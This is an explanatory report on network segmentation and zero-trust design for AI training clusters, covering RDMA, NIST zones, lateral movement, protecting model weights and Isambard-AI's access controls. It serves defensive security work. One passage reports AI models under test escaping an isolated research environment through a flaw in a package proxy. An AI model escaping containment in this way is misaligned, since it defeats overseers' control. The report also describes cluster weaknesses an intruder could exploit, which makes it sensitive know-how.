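# Network segmentation and zero-trust architecture inside AI training clusters

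## The networks of a training cluster and what they carry

An AI training cluster is a group of servers that work together to train one model. Each server, or compute node, holds several accelerators, which are processors suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A large language model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so engineers split the work across thousands of accelerators and join them with very fast networks. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes a single network at Meta that spans several data-centre buildings and carries jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs.

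This tight coupling makes a cluster hard to defend. Ordinary network security relies on segmentation, which means dividing a network so that machines in one part can reach another part only through controlled points. These points can reduce speed and add delay, but training needs to move enormous volumes of data with almost no delay. Supercomputers had this problem before AI training clusters did. They also shaped the architecture of AI data centres, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so much of the guidance for supercomputers applies to training clusters too.

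### One job's path through the cluster

A researcher starts a training job from a laptop on the corporate network, which also carries the company's email, documents and source code. The researcher opens a remote session on a login node, a server at the edge of the cluster where users edit files and submit jobs. Many people share each login node, and Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, warn that one user can see the commands another issues there. They add that login nodes and neighbouring servers are the only part of a supercomputer connected directly to outside networks.

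A researcher submits a short script that specifies how many accelerators a job needs and for how long. The scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes, queues the job and assigns compute nodes to it. It runs on management servers and has high privileges because it starts programs on behalf of every user. An intruder who controls the scheduler can gain those privileges.

Once enough nodes are free, the scheduler starts a copy of the training program on each. The copies read training data from shared file servers and periodically write a checkpoint to storage. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and whatever else the job needs to resume after a failure.

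A training job may also need internet access, for example to download code, and sites differ in how they provide it. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) compares three supercomputers. Compute nodes on Snellius could open outbound connections directly. Those on LUMI connected through address translation, which hides internal addresses behind a shared one, and those on Frontier had to use a web proxy that cut off long-lived connections. Someone could also use any of these routes to take data out of the cluster.

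Administrators can reach each server by a different route, through its baseboard management controller. This small, separate computer can restart or repair the server even when the main operating system has failed. Ordinary users do not need access to these controllers.

### The map of networks

The job and the people who maintain its machines between them use six networks.

| Network | What it joins | What it carries |
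|---|---|---|
| Corporate network | Laptops, office services, code repositories | Email, source code, logins to the cluster |
| Front-end network | Login nodes, scheduler, compute nodes, outside services | Job submissions, downloads, logs |
| Storage network | Compute nodes and file servers | Training data and checkpoints |
| Management network | Hardware controllers, switches, power units, administrators' servers | Installation, monitoring, power control, repair |
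| Training fabric | Accelerators in different servers | Intermediate results of training |
| Accelerator links | Accelerators inside one server or rack | The most frequent exchanges of intermediate results |

Vendors name and divide these networks differently. Oracle, which rents clusters to cloud customers, counts three and includes storage in the front end. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes four. In that design, a tray with four GB200 GPUs has 1,600 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of capacity into the training fabric, 800 Gb/s into the front-end network, and a single 1 Gb/s port for management. NVLink, NVIDIA's own accelerator link, joins all 72 GPUs in a rack.

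Networks drawn separately on a diagram may share the same cables. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a design for clusters of Rubin GPUs, the training fabric has its own switches, but storage and everyday management traffic share one Ethernet network, where software labels keep them apart. The everyday management network also gives users their route to the scheduler and connects the cluster to outside code repositories, so it is also part of the front end. Hardware controllers have a separate network. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with just two physical networks, one for training and one shared by data, checkpoints and management. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has one set of network cards for training and another for storage. Separating traffic with labels costs less than installing separate cables, but a mistake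 in a switch's configuration can remove the separation.

Engineers separated many of these networks for speed. The AMD cluster has two networks so that storage traffic does not slow training, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* gives a similar reason for separating Ethernet from the training fabric. This kind of separation does not necessarily isolate users who distrust each other. NVIDIA states that its design supports several teams but not several tenants, which are customers or projects that must be kept apart on shared hardware. Yet many clusters have tenants. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with 5,448 accelerator chips, serves universities, companies and start-ups, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

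Storage is a weak point in these networks. Guo and colleagues explain that most supercomputer file systems leave access control to the operating systems of the machines that use them. A rogue machine that connects to such a file system therefore controls all the data on it.

### How RDMA bypasses the operating system

Most programs send data through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel copies the data into its own memory, cuts it into packets, applies any firewall rules and hands the packets to the network card. The receiving machine's kernel reverses these steps. Firewalls, access controls and monitoring tools usually sit in or next to the kernel because ordinary traffic must pass through it. At hundreds of gigabits per second, however, the copying and the processor time become a bottleneck (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026).

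Remote direct memory access (RDMA) takes the kernel out of the path. Suppose server A wants to write data into the memory of server B:

1. A program on B registers a region of memory with B's network card and obtains a key for that region.
2. A and B each set up a queue pair, which is the card's record of a connection. They exchange queue-pair numbers, the memory address and the key.
3. The program on A puts a request in its queue: write these bytes to that address on B.
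4. A's card reads the bytes straight from memory, which can be an accelerator's own memory, and sends them in packets that carry the queue-pair number, a sequence number, the address and the key.
5. B's card checks those fields and writes the bytes into B's memory. No software on B takes part.
6. B's card sends an acknowledgement, and A's card marks the request as complete.

The kernel helps with the set-up in the first two steps and can refuse it, but it handles none of the data after that. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) point out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses every security feature in it. The usual encryption is also unavailable. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, needs software at both ends, and *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that RDMA leaves none at the receiving end, although some cards can encrypt in hardware instead. The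 card's own check in step 5 remains, but Heer and colleagues consider it insufficient and cite earlier work in which researchers hijacked RDMA connections.

These gaps reflect RDMA's origins. InfiniBand, a network technology built around RDMA, was meant for supercomputers with many users but, according to Oracle, no adversaries among them. RDMA also runs over Ethernet in a version called RoCE, which Meta's multi-building network uses.

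### All-reduce and all-to-all

Two patterns of communication account for much of the traffic on the training fabric, and they strain security controls in different ways.

In the simplest method of sharing the work, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. Each accelerator computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight, indicating how to adjust that weight. To keep the copies identical, the accelerators perform an all-reduce, which combines all their gradients and gives each accelerator the result.

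For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the gradient takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). If each of 1,024 accelerators sent its gradient to all the others, each would send about 143,000 GB, which takes 48 minutes on a 400 Gb/s link. A ring all-reduce is far cheaper. The N accelerators form a circle and cut the gradient, of size M, into N chunks. In each round every accelerator passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After N − 1 rounds each accelerator holds one finished chunk, and another N − 1 rounds pass the finished chunks around until every accelerator has all of them. Each one has then sent 2(N − 1) chunks of size M/N:

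data sent per accelerator = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M

Four accelerators would each send six chunks of 35 GB, or 210 GB. As the number of accelerators grows, the amount each one sends approaches twice the size of the gradient, or about 280 GB. A 400 Gb/s link moves 50 GB per second, so sending 280 GB takes 5.6 seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a data centre with 800 Gb/s per GPU, which cuts the time to 2.8 seconds. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems provide 1.6 Tb/s, which cuts it to 1.4 seconds.

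Real jobs spend less time waiting for the network than these figures suggest. Engineers shard the model, so each accelerator holds and synchronises only part of it. An accelerator with one sixty-fourth of the weights sends about 4.4 GB, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 400 Gb/s. Engineers also overlap communication with computation, and Si and colleagues report that computation often hides the largest transfers well.

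Small, frequent exchanges are harder to overlap with computation. When engineers split individual layers of a model across accelerators, each layer needs several all-reduces of its own. Avesani and colleagues give a small example in which an all-reduce occurs every 1.5 milliseconds. Engineers usually keep this traffic on the accelerator links, because delay grows quickly with distance. In Meta's network, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings. Accelerators also wait for one another, so a few slow ones can hold up the whole job. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on up to 4,096 GPUs, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) identifies communication, more than arithmetic, as the limit at large scale. Operators therefore have good reason to be wary of any security device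 in the path of this traffic.

The all-to-all comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one or a few experts. The experts sit on different accelerators, so every accelerator has different data to send to every other, and the results then travel back. Avesani and colleagues calculate the load for eight accelerators that each hold 50 megabytes (MB) of token data. Each accelerator sends 43.75 MB per exchange. There are two exchanges on the way forward through the layer and two on the way back, so each accelerator sends 175 MB in all.

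That volume is modest, but the number of connections grows with the square of the group's size. In a ring of 1,024 accelerators, each sends to one neighbour, making 1,024 sender-receiver pairs. In an all-to-all exchange, each sends to the 1,023 others, making 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 pairs. A model with 60 such layers and four exchanges per layer would produce about 251 million pairwise transfers in one pass forward and back. An operator can apply a rule such as "only machines in this job may communicate" once, when the job starts. Checking each transfer would require hundreds of millions of decisions while the accelerators wait. An unusual connection also wouldn't stand out, because every machine in the group has a legitimate reason to contact every other.

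### What an intruder may want

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) names capable states and sophisticated insiders as the adversaries to plan for. The weights are the most obvious target. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that whoever steals them gets a ready-to-use product of the developer's data, computing and research. The storage network's file servers hold the weights in checkpoints, along with the training data. During training, the weights are also in the accelerators' memory. Copying out the 140 GB of weights from the model above would take about 19 minutes over a 1 Gb/s connection.

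Algorithms are harder to protect because they are small. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. A limit on outbound traffic that slows the theft of weights would not stop the theft of those lines, and the code also exists on laptops and in repositories on the corporate network. Algorithms are also valuable. According to a later RAND report, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

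Some intruders want only computing time, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. Others may want to do damage, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists sabotage alongside theft among the likely aims of states such as China and Russia. Sabotage may require little access. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research which found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant however large the training set is, so altering a few files could be enough. The FAR.AI talk also recommends treating AI systems inside the data centre as a new kind of insider threat.

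Intruders usually have to move from the first machine or account they compromise to others before they reach their target, which is called lateral movement. For example, an intruder might steal a researcher's password, log in to a login node, find an administrator's credentials there and use them to reach the scheduler. Lateral movement can be very quick in a cluster. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, full administrative rights on one compute node may amount to full rights on all of them.

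Segmentation is meant to slow lateral movement by forcing the intruder through controlled points. A common example is a bastion, or jump host, a hardened machine that all administrative logins must pass through, so the operator can require strong proof of identity and keep records in one place.

### Five views of where the boundaries belong

Security engineers broadly agree that a cluster needs control points but disagree about where to put them. The traditional approach divides the cluster into zones, such as NIST's four for access, management, computing and storage, and leaves the training fabric open inside its zone. Zero trust checks each request against identity and policy, even if it comes from the internal network. Another approach isolates tenants in the fabric's hardware. It uses partition keys, which are labels that determine which InfiniBand endpoints may communicate, and data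 processing units (DPUs), which are network cards that can enforce rules outside the control of the server's operating system. Others would encrypt the traffic between accelerators so that an intruder on the fabric could not read it. The strictest approach disconnects the cluster from all outside networks and keeps the systems with direct access to model weights in small enclaves within it.

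## Separate zones around an open training fabric

Supercomputer operators have long kept the machine apart from other networks, put strong controls at the few places where traffic enters or leaves, and let the compute nodes inside exchange data freely. *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* (Lee, 2026) describes the conditions behind this arrangement at American government laboratories, where supercomputers served a small number of vetted researchers, often had no outside connection, and could not use controls that crippled a large simulation. Inside the perimeter, operators traditionally left network security to each user's own programs, according to *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016), and most programs had little. MPI frameworks, which programs on different nodes use to exchange data, neither encrypt messages nor verify the sender, and few sites adopted the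 efforts to add security, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024).

NIST has turned this practice into guidance. The first document, Special Publication 800-223 (Guo and colleagues, February 2024), is a conceptual guide to a supercomputer's parts and the threats to each. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) then proposed adjustments to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and NIST issued the final version as Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026). The final version is intended as "practical, performance-conscious security guidance". Both the draft and the final version adapt 60 controls to supercomputers and build on NIST's moderate baseline, a set of controls for systems whose compromise would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. A company that expects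 attacks from capable states would need further controls.

The case for leaving the training fabric open inside is that checking every transfer on it could stall a training job. Researchers log in only a few times a day, so checking every login adds almost no delay. Guo and colleagues therefore advise operators to measure how much each security tool reduces performance and to apply different rules to different types of node. The draft overlay likewise calls for the most detailed logs from the management servers and the least detailed from the compute nodes.

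Researchers also write their own software. An office can limit laptops to a list of approved programs, but such a list would soon be out of date for a researcher who changes the training code several times a day. Operators of research clusters therefore tend to let users run any software they like but restrict what that software can reach.

### The four zones

Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones, and the draft overlay specifies who may enter each.

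- **Access zone.** This contains the login nodes, web portals and data transfer nodes, which move large files in and out. All authorised users and administrators may enter, after multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof such as a hardware key).
- **Management zone.** This contains the scheduler, the configuration databases, the logs and the services that other machines need, such as name lookup. Only administrators may log in. Users send requests to the scheduler through its commands.
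- **Computing zone.** This contains the compute nodes and the training fabric. A user may enter only the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to that user.
- **Storage zone.** This contains the parallel file systems, which spread data over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read it at once. Users can read and write files but cannot log in to the servers.

Under the draft, privileges in one zone do not automatically extend to another, and administrators reach the management zone through a path that ordinary users do not use. The draft also bars users from running their own software in the management or storage zones.

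Access rules are looser inside the perimeter. A user who has passed multi-factor authentication can move between nodes without repeating it, unless they switch to another identity. Operators often set the re-login interval to infinity, because an interruption could hang a long job. Guo and colleagues treat connections between a job's processes as authorised if they stay within the computing zone. They also accept that encrypting internal traffic may be impractical for now, though they expect that better hardware and software may change this. In the meantime, they suggest using private networks with no route to the outside.

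### A network for each purpose

In the 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues call separate physical networks "highly recommended". The management network connects the hardware controllers, and only administrators can access it. A high-performance network connects the compute nodes to one another and to fast storage. A third network lets users reach the compute nodes from the login nodes. Each network uses its own range of private addresses.

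Separate networks limit an intruder whether or not anyone detects the intrusion. Someone who controls a login node has no route to the hardware controllers, even with stolen passwords. Separation also makes monitoring easier, because each network carries a narrow range of traffic. If one network fails, administrators can use another to diagnose the fault.

The weak points are the machines that connect to more than one network. A compute node typically connects to the user network, the fabric and storage, so an intruder who controls its operating system can pass traffic between them. Operators gain more protection by reducing the number of such machines than by adding networks.

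Crossings to the internet need particular care. Guo and colleagues warn that address translation and proxies can themselves be security risks. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that AI models under test had escaped an isolated research environment through a flaw in its one permitted crossing, a proxy for software packages. The company then removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research networks and designed its controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In a zoned design, this means placing at least two independent barriers at each important crossing.

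### Why only trusted machines may mount the file system

To use a shared file system, a machine mounts it, which makes the remote files appear as local folders. That machine's own operating system usually enforces the permissions, so a typical request works like this:

1. A program on a compute node asks to open a file. The node's operating system knows that the program belongs to, say, user 1001.
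2. The node sends a request to the file server with that user number.
3. Either the node or the server compares the number with the file's permissions.
4. If they match, the server returns the data.

The server has no independent proof that user 1001 made the request. On a rogue machine, the intruder has root, the Linux account with unlimited rights, and can put any user number in the request. By claiming to be user 1002, the intruder can read that user's checkpoints or alter that user's training data.

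The damage can spread beyond the files. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine could forge packets on the high-speed network and perhaps gain privileges in other zones. An intruder could gain such privileges by, for example, editing the script that runs whenever user 1002 logs in, which would then run the intruder's commands with that user's rights.

They therefore advise operators not to mount a file system outside its security boundary unless its protocol properly authenticates users. For an AI company, this rules out mounting the training file system on researchers' laptops or on servers that handle customer requests. Those machines should receive copies of particular files instead.

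Encrypting the whole file system still gives every machine that mounts it the same access. Separate keys for each user or group would help, and would keep files secret even from administrators who lack the key. But a training job needs its key while it runs, so an intruder with root on one of its nodes could probably take the key from memory.

### Extending the zones to an AI company

NIST's four zones cover only the supercomputer. An AI company also has a corporate network, developer machines that hold code and credentials, and inference servers, which run finished models for customers. Some companies already keep research apart from the rest of the business. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes research environments that the company created to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets while leaving researchers enough access to work. The environments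 run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where software-defined private networks can isolate traffic without separate cables.

The simplest extension is to treat everything beyond the four zones as outside. The draft overlay already classes connections from the corporate network to the access zone as external, like those from the internet. Inference servers belong outside too, because they accept requests from strangers.

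The table below applies NIST's rules to such a company. The entries for developer machines, software downloads and inference extend NIST's scheme.

| Opens the connection | Receives it | Purpose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer machines | Access zone | Logins, job submission, uploads | Multi-factor authentication |
| Administrators' machines | Management zone | Configuration and repair | Bastion on a separate path |
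| Access zone | Management zone | Job requests | Scheduler commands only, no login |
| Access zone | Computing zone | Users' sessions on their own nodes | Entry only while the user's job runs there |
| Access zone | Storage zone | Reading and writing files | File service only, no login |
| Access zone | Internet and code repositories | Datasets and software | Transfer node or proxy with approved destinations |
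| Management zone | Other three zones | Installation, starting jobs, monitoring | Management network |
| Computing zone | Computing zone | Training traffic | Open inside the zone, with no route out |
| Computing zone | Storage zone | Training data and checkpoints | File system mounted on registered nodes only |
| Computing and storage zones | Management zone | Name lookup, time, logs | Named services only |
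| Access zone | Inference servers | Release of finished weights | Approval before each transfer |

A firewall should refuse every connection that does not appear in the table. Developer machines cannot contact storage directly, and inference servers cannot open any connection into the cluster. The firewall can enforce direction by letting one side open a connection and allowing only replies from the other. A customer who breaks into an inference server could then steal the model on it, but would have no direct route to unreleased models or training data.

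This scheme is less suited to some newer training methods, in which a model writes code during training and the cluster runs it. The computing zone then contains programs that no employee has read. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run such code, and for software that a model's output could compromise. In a zoned cluster, model-written code would need a separate zone with no route to the fabric or the internet.

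### A dataset going in and a checkpoint coming out

Suppose a company licenses 20 terabytes of text from an outside supplier. The data would reach the accelerators in five steps:

1. A researcher logs in to the access zone and starts the download on a data transfer node.
2. The node fetches the files from the supplier.
3. The node scans the files for malware and computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
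4. The node writes the files to the storage zone, in a folder that only the project's members can read.
5. The researcher submits a job. The scheduler assigns compute nodes, which check the hashes and read the data.

In the second step, speed and security conflict even at the perimeter. At 100 Gb/s the download takes about 27 minutes, but behind a firewall that can inspect only 10 Gb/s it takes almost four and a half hours. Many sites therefore keep firewalls out of this path. As a compromise, the draft overlay lets a security device inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues at full speed. The device can raise an alarm but cannot stop a malicious file from arriving.

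Guo and colleagues suggest scanning for malware as files arrive, because scanning a petabyte of stored data would take too long and slow the running jobs. The hashes reveal any tampering after the third step, but they give no protection if the supplier's data was already poisoned. As an example of the fourth step, Prout and colleagues changed the operating system at MIT Lincoln Laboratory so that users can share files only within approved groups, and a named data steward decides who joins each group.

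A finished model leaves by a narrower path. The company could release it in four steps:

1. The compute nodes write a checkpoint to the storage zone.
2. A short job copies out the weights, leaves behind the data needed only to resume training, and computes a hash.
3. A second employee approves the release of the file with that hash.
4. A transfer node sends the file to the inference servers, which check the hash before they load it.

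The 70-billion-weight model from the previous section takes up 140 GB, which a 100 Gb/s link can send in about 11 seconds. A thief using the same path would finish before anyone could respond to an alert. The approval therefore has to be a technical condition that the transfer node cannot override, such as a signature that a separate gateway checks.

### Root on one node

The main objection to this design comes from NIST's own guide, which warns that in some configurations root access on one compute node amounts to root access on every other. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the way supercomputers delegate authority. The file system accepts the user IDs that a compute node sends, and other services may also trust the node to identify who is making a request. The mounting rule does not help, because a compromised compute node is already a registered machine inside the boundary.

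An intruder who gains root on one node may face no further obstacle inside an open training fabric. Many compute nodes run identical software, so a flaw that gives root on one probably gives it on the rest. Some have no disks and load their operating system over the network, and a carelessly built system image can include login keys. RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel's protections.

Defenders of the design reply that an intruder will struggle to get that far, and will find little on any one node. Ordinary users do not have root, and the small entrance forces an outsider to get past multi-factor authentication and then find a flaw that grants higher rights. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has added several further measures, which Prout and colleagues describe:

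- **Whole-node allocation.** Once a user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs can run there. Users can log in only to nodes where they have a job running.
- **Hidden processes.** Users cannot see one another's programs or commands. This setting protected the laboratory from a flaw in the Slurm scheduler before anyone had announced it.
- **A user-based firewall.** When a program opens a connection, the receiving node asks the sending node which user owns the program. It accepts the connection if the same user owns both ends, or if the sender belongs to a group that the receiving program admits. The firewall checks only new connections, so it does not slow the data that follows.
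- **Cleared accelerators.** GPUs do not erase their memory between jobs, so a script clears them when each job ends.

In NIST's guidance, Guo and colleagues recommend a broader version of the last measure, which they call node sanitization. They advise operators to reset the GPUs after a job, reboot the node, validate its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) and check that nobody has changed critical files. The reboot removes malicious programs that exist only in memory. The node is idle during sanitization, so operators have to balance these steps against keeping the machine busy.

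These measures work much better against an intruder with a stolen user account than against one with root. With an ordinary account, an intruder can enter only the nodes that run the victim's jobs and can't see anyone else's work there. But the hidden processes, login limits and firewall all depend on the node's operating system, which an intruder with root controls. Such an intruder could, for example, make the sending node give the firewall a false user name. Prout and colleagues claim only that their system greatly reduces accidental leaks and confines misbehaving code to one user's account, and they report no test against an intruder with root. They also acknowledge that the firewall covers RDMA on the fabric only when a program sets up its connection over ordinary TCP, so programs that use InfiniBand's own connection manager bypass it.

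Large training runs weaken the reply further. When one job fills the cluster, every node belongs to the same user, so neither whole-node allocation nor the user-based firewall separates the nodes from each other. An intruder on one node can contact all the others, which together hold the entire model. Nodes are sanitized between jobs, so during a training run they can go weeks without it. The draft overlay also notes that long jobs may run past an operator's deadline for installing security fixes, leaving known flaws open.

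As a partial remedy, an operator could stop the job once a week after a checkpoint, then patch, reboot and verify every node. If this took 20 minutes, it would use 0.2% of the week, or about 1,400 GPU-hours on a 4,096-GPU job. An intruder would then have to break in again each week or hide somewhere that survives a reboot, such as firmware or the shared file system.

The small entrance depends on the operator having few users and knowing them well. Lee, who helped write the overlay and now works for the security company ShorePoint, argues that this condition is disappearing. Lee's example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that will connect national laboratories' supercomputers to commercial clouds, industry partners and many more researchers. Someone who stole an account at one institution could then get into machines at another, and a compromised software package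 could run on all of them. ShorePoint stands to gain from such warnings, but the draft overlay also concedes that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay. The argument is weaker for a company that trains models on its own cluster with a few hundred staff.

Operators can also make the zones smaller. Guo and colleagues note that in a virtualised cluster, where software defines the machines and networks, an operator can place each job in its own isolated computing zone. An intruder with root access inside one virtual machine would then have to break out of it, or find a path through shared storage, to reach another job. Nodes within a job would still be open to one another.

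## Zero trust: checking identity at every request

In a zoned cluster, machines are trusted based on their network location. The file server trusts any registered compute node, and processes inside the computing zone accept one another's connections. A zero-trust system trusts a connection from the next rack no more than one from the internet, and it checks every request for who is asking, from which machine, and whether policy allows it.

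*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), issued as NIST Special Publication 800-207, sets out the standard description of zero trust. Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already on the network. They had in mind ordinary organisations with offices, laptops and cloud services, and some of their requirements are hard to meet in a training cluster.

### One request, step by step

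Rose and colleagues divide access control among three components. The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the connection and lets through only what the administrator has approved. The enforcement point can be a program on the user's laptop, a gateway in front of the resource, or both.

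Suppose a researcher wants to open a folder of checkpoints from a company laptop:

1. A small program on the laptop, called an agent, intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine weighs the available signals, approves or refuses the request, and logs the decision.
4. If the answer is yes, the administrator sends connection details, such as an address and a session key, to the agent and to a gateway in front of the storage.
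5. The agent and the gateway connect, and encrypted data flows between them.
6. The administrator closes the connection when the work is done, when the session times out, or when a security alert arrives.

The first four steps use the control plane, a separate channel for decisions and configuration. The files travel over the data plane in step 5, and the policy engine never handles them.

In step 3 the engine checks the account's privileges, how the researcher logged in, and the time and place of the request. It compares the laptop's software and security patches with the company's inventory. It also checks reports of current attacks and the resource's requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Some engines grant access only if the request meets every criterion on a list. Others compute a weighted score and compare it with a threshold for that resource.

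An engine can also use past behaviour. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the same account suddenly requests more than 100, the engine can raise an alert. An engine that evaluates each request separately is faster, but it may miss an intruder who uses a stolen account only for things its owner is allowed to do.

The policy engine and administrator are attractive targets. An intruder who controls the administrator can open connections that policy forbids, and an outage can stop everyone from working.

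### From Google's offices to government guidance

Rose and colleagues trace the idea of zero trust to a US defence project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised the weaknesses of relying on a perimeter in 2004. John Kindervag later coined the term at the research firm Forrester.

Google built an influential early version of zero trust for its own staff. Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who breaches a company's perimeter has fairly easy access to everything inside, so Google was moving its corporate applications to the internet and removing its privileged internal network. Ward wrote that even in Google's buildings, staff devices joined a network that reached only the internet and a few basic services.

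The system depended on an inventory of devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google combined more than 15 data sources, with about three million changes a day, to give every device a trust tier. Each application required a minimum tier, so a laptop without a critical security patch might reach only the services needed to repair it. Changes in a device's status usually took effect at the gateways in less than a second.

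Keeping the records accurate was harder. A typing error could make a device lose access, and technicians often corrupted records by moving parts between machines during repairs. A training cluster would have the same problem, since technicians regularly replace failed parts in its thousands of servers.

A 2021 US executive order made zero trust a goal for federal agencies, and NIST has since published a practice guide, SP 1800-35, with working demonstrations. The guide deals mainly with rules based on the identity of whoever is requesting access, according to *Everything you need to know about NIST's new guidance in "SP 1800-35"*, an explainer from the network company Cloudflare. NIST also demonstrates microsegmentation, which divides a network down to single machines, jobs or services.

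The National Security Agency added more detailed instructions in January 2026. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) arranges the 152 activities in the Pentagon's zero-trust strategy into five phases. At the end of that month, NSA (2026) released guidelines for Phases One and Two, which lead to the Pentagon's "target level". Defence agencies must complete 91 activities to reach it, and the Pentagon aims to implement its zero-trust framework by fiscal year 2027, MeriTalk reports.

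### Where a cluster can check requests

Operators can place enforcement points easily at the entrance to a cluster, but with more difficulty closer to the accelerators.

A browser sends a web portal separate requests, each of which can carry a token that proves who the user is. A proxy in front of the portal can check the token on every request. A person makes only a few requests a second, so they won't notice a check that takes several milliseconds.

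Researchers usually log in to a login node over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command lines. The node checks their identity once, when they connect. Their commands then travel inside an encrypted session that may last all day, and the node's operating system decides what each researcher may do. If a credential expires after an hour, an intruder who steals it cannot start a new session after that. But a session that is already open continues, so the operator needs a separate way to end it.

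The scheduler can check every job submission and refuse it based on the researcher's project, the number of nodes or the software that the job will run. In Kubernetes, an admission controller inspects each job's specification before the job starts. But the job may then run for weeks on that single decision. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that supercomputer sites verify the user's identity but do not keep checking whether a running job still does what the user intended.

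Cloud object storage receives each read or write as a web request with a credential attached, so the service can check each one. A parallel file system usually offers no comparable check once a node has mounted it. An operator could keep model weights in object storage and copy them to the parallel file system only when a job needs them. This would add a transfer but leave fewer weights exposed to a compromised node.

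Hardware management controllers run fixed software from the manufacturer, so an operator usually cannot install an agent on them. For such equipment, Rose and colleagues suggest one gateway at the edge of the whole group. An administrator proves their identity to the gateway and then reaches the devices behind it. However, the gateway may not be able to protect each device individually, and the administrator may see devices they have no right to use. Each controller therefore still needs its own login.

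An RDMA transfer on the training fabric does not pass through any software that could consult a policy engine. The receiving network card checks that the sender has the information needed to access a region of memory, but it does not identify the person or job behind the transfer.

A policy check on each transfer would also be too slow. In the mixture-of-experts example from the first section, each of 1,024 accelerators makes 60 × 4 × 1,023 = 245,520 transfers in one forward and backward pass. If an accelerator sent them one at a time and waited one millisecond for permission each time, the checks would add about four minutes to the pass.

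Before the first transfer, the scheduler chooses the nodes, network equipment determines which of them can reach one another, and the kernel helps set up each RDMA connection. An operator can put a check at any of these steps because each happens once per job or once per connection.

### Isambard-AI's access design

The British supercomputer Isambard-AI is the main documented example of zero trust in an AI cluster. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes its design, which takes NIST's four zones and adds a fifth for security monitoring. The access zone is in a public cloud, physically separate from the supercomputer, and the monitoring is in a different cloud account. An intruder who broke into the login website would therefore still be outside the supercomputer's network.

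A researcher who wants a command line on Isambard-AI goes through these steps:

1. The researcher runs a small program on a laptop. It sends the public half of the researcher's SSH key to Isambard's access service and opens a login page.
2. The researcher logs in with a university account. MyAccessID, a login service for European research, confirms the result to Isambard's identity broker.
3. The broker checks with the project portal that the researcher has permission, and obtains a list of the researcher's active projects.
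4. A certificate authority signs the key. The resulting SSH certificate is valid for a short time and names the accounts that the researcher may use.
5. The researcher connects through a bastion to the login node, which accepts the certificate.

Each researcher has a separate Linux account for every project, so access to one project does not give access to another. A project's leader can remove members, and all members lose access when the project ends. People who leave their university also lose access, because they can no longer log in there. People whose employers are outside MyAccessID, including staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute, use accounts that the Isambard team manages.

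This arrangement is called federated sign-on, because one organisation accepts logins from many others. Alam and colleagues explain in their slides that they did not want to hold users' credentials. The drawback is that Isambard-AI has to rely on each university to verify its own people. eduGAIN, the worldwide system that links academic logins, connects more than 8,000 identity and service providers. Alam and colleagues note that it lacks features for controlling how carefully universities verify their users.

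Administrators follow a different route. The Isambard team planned for about 20 of them, each with a separate account and a hardware key for multi-factor login. At least one colleague confirms a new administrator's identity. To repair the cluster, an administrator joins an encrypted private network, passes through a dedicated bastion and uses a temporary role. No role gives administrator rights over every service. People outside the team can also operate kill switches that disconnect a suspicious user or, in an emergency, close the bastions to everyone.

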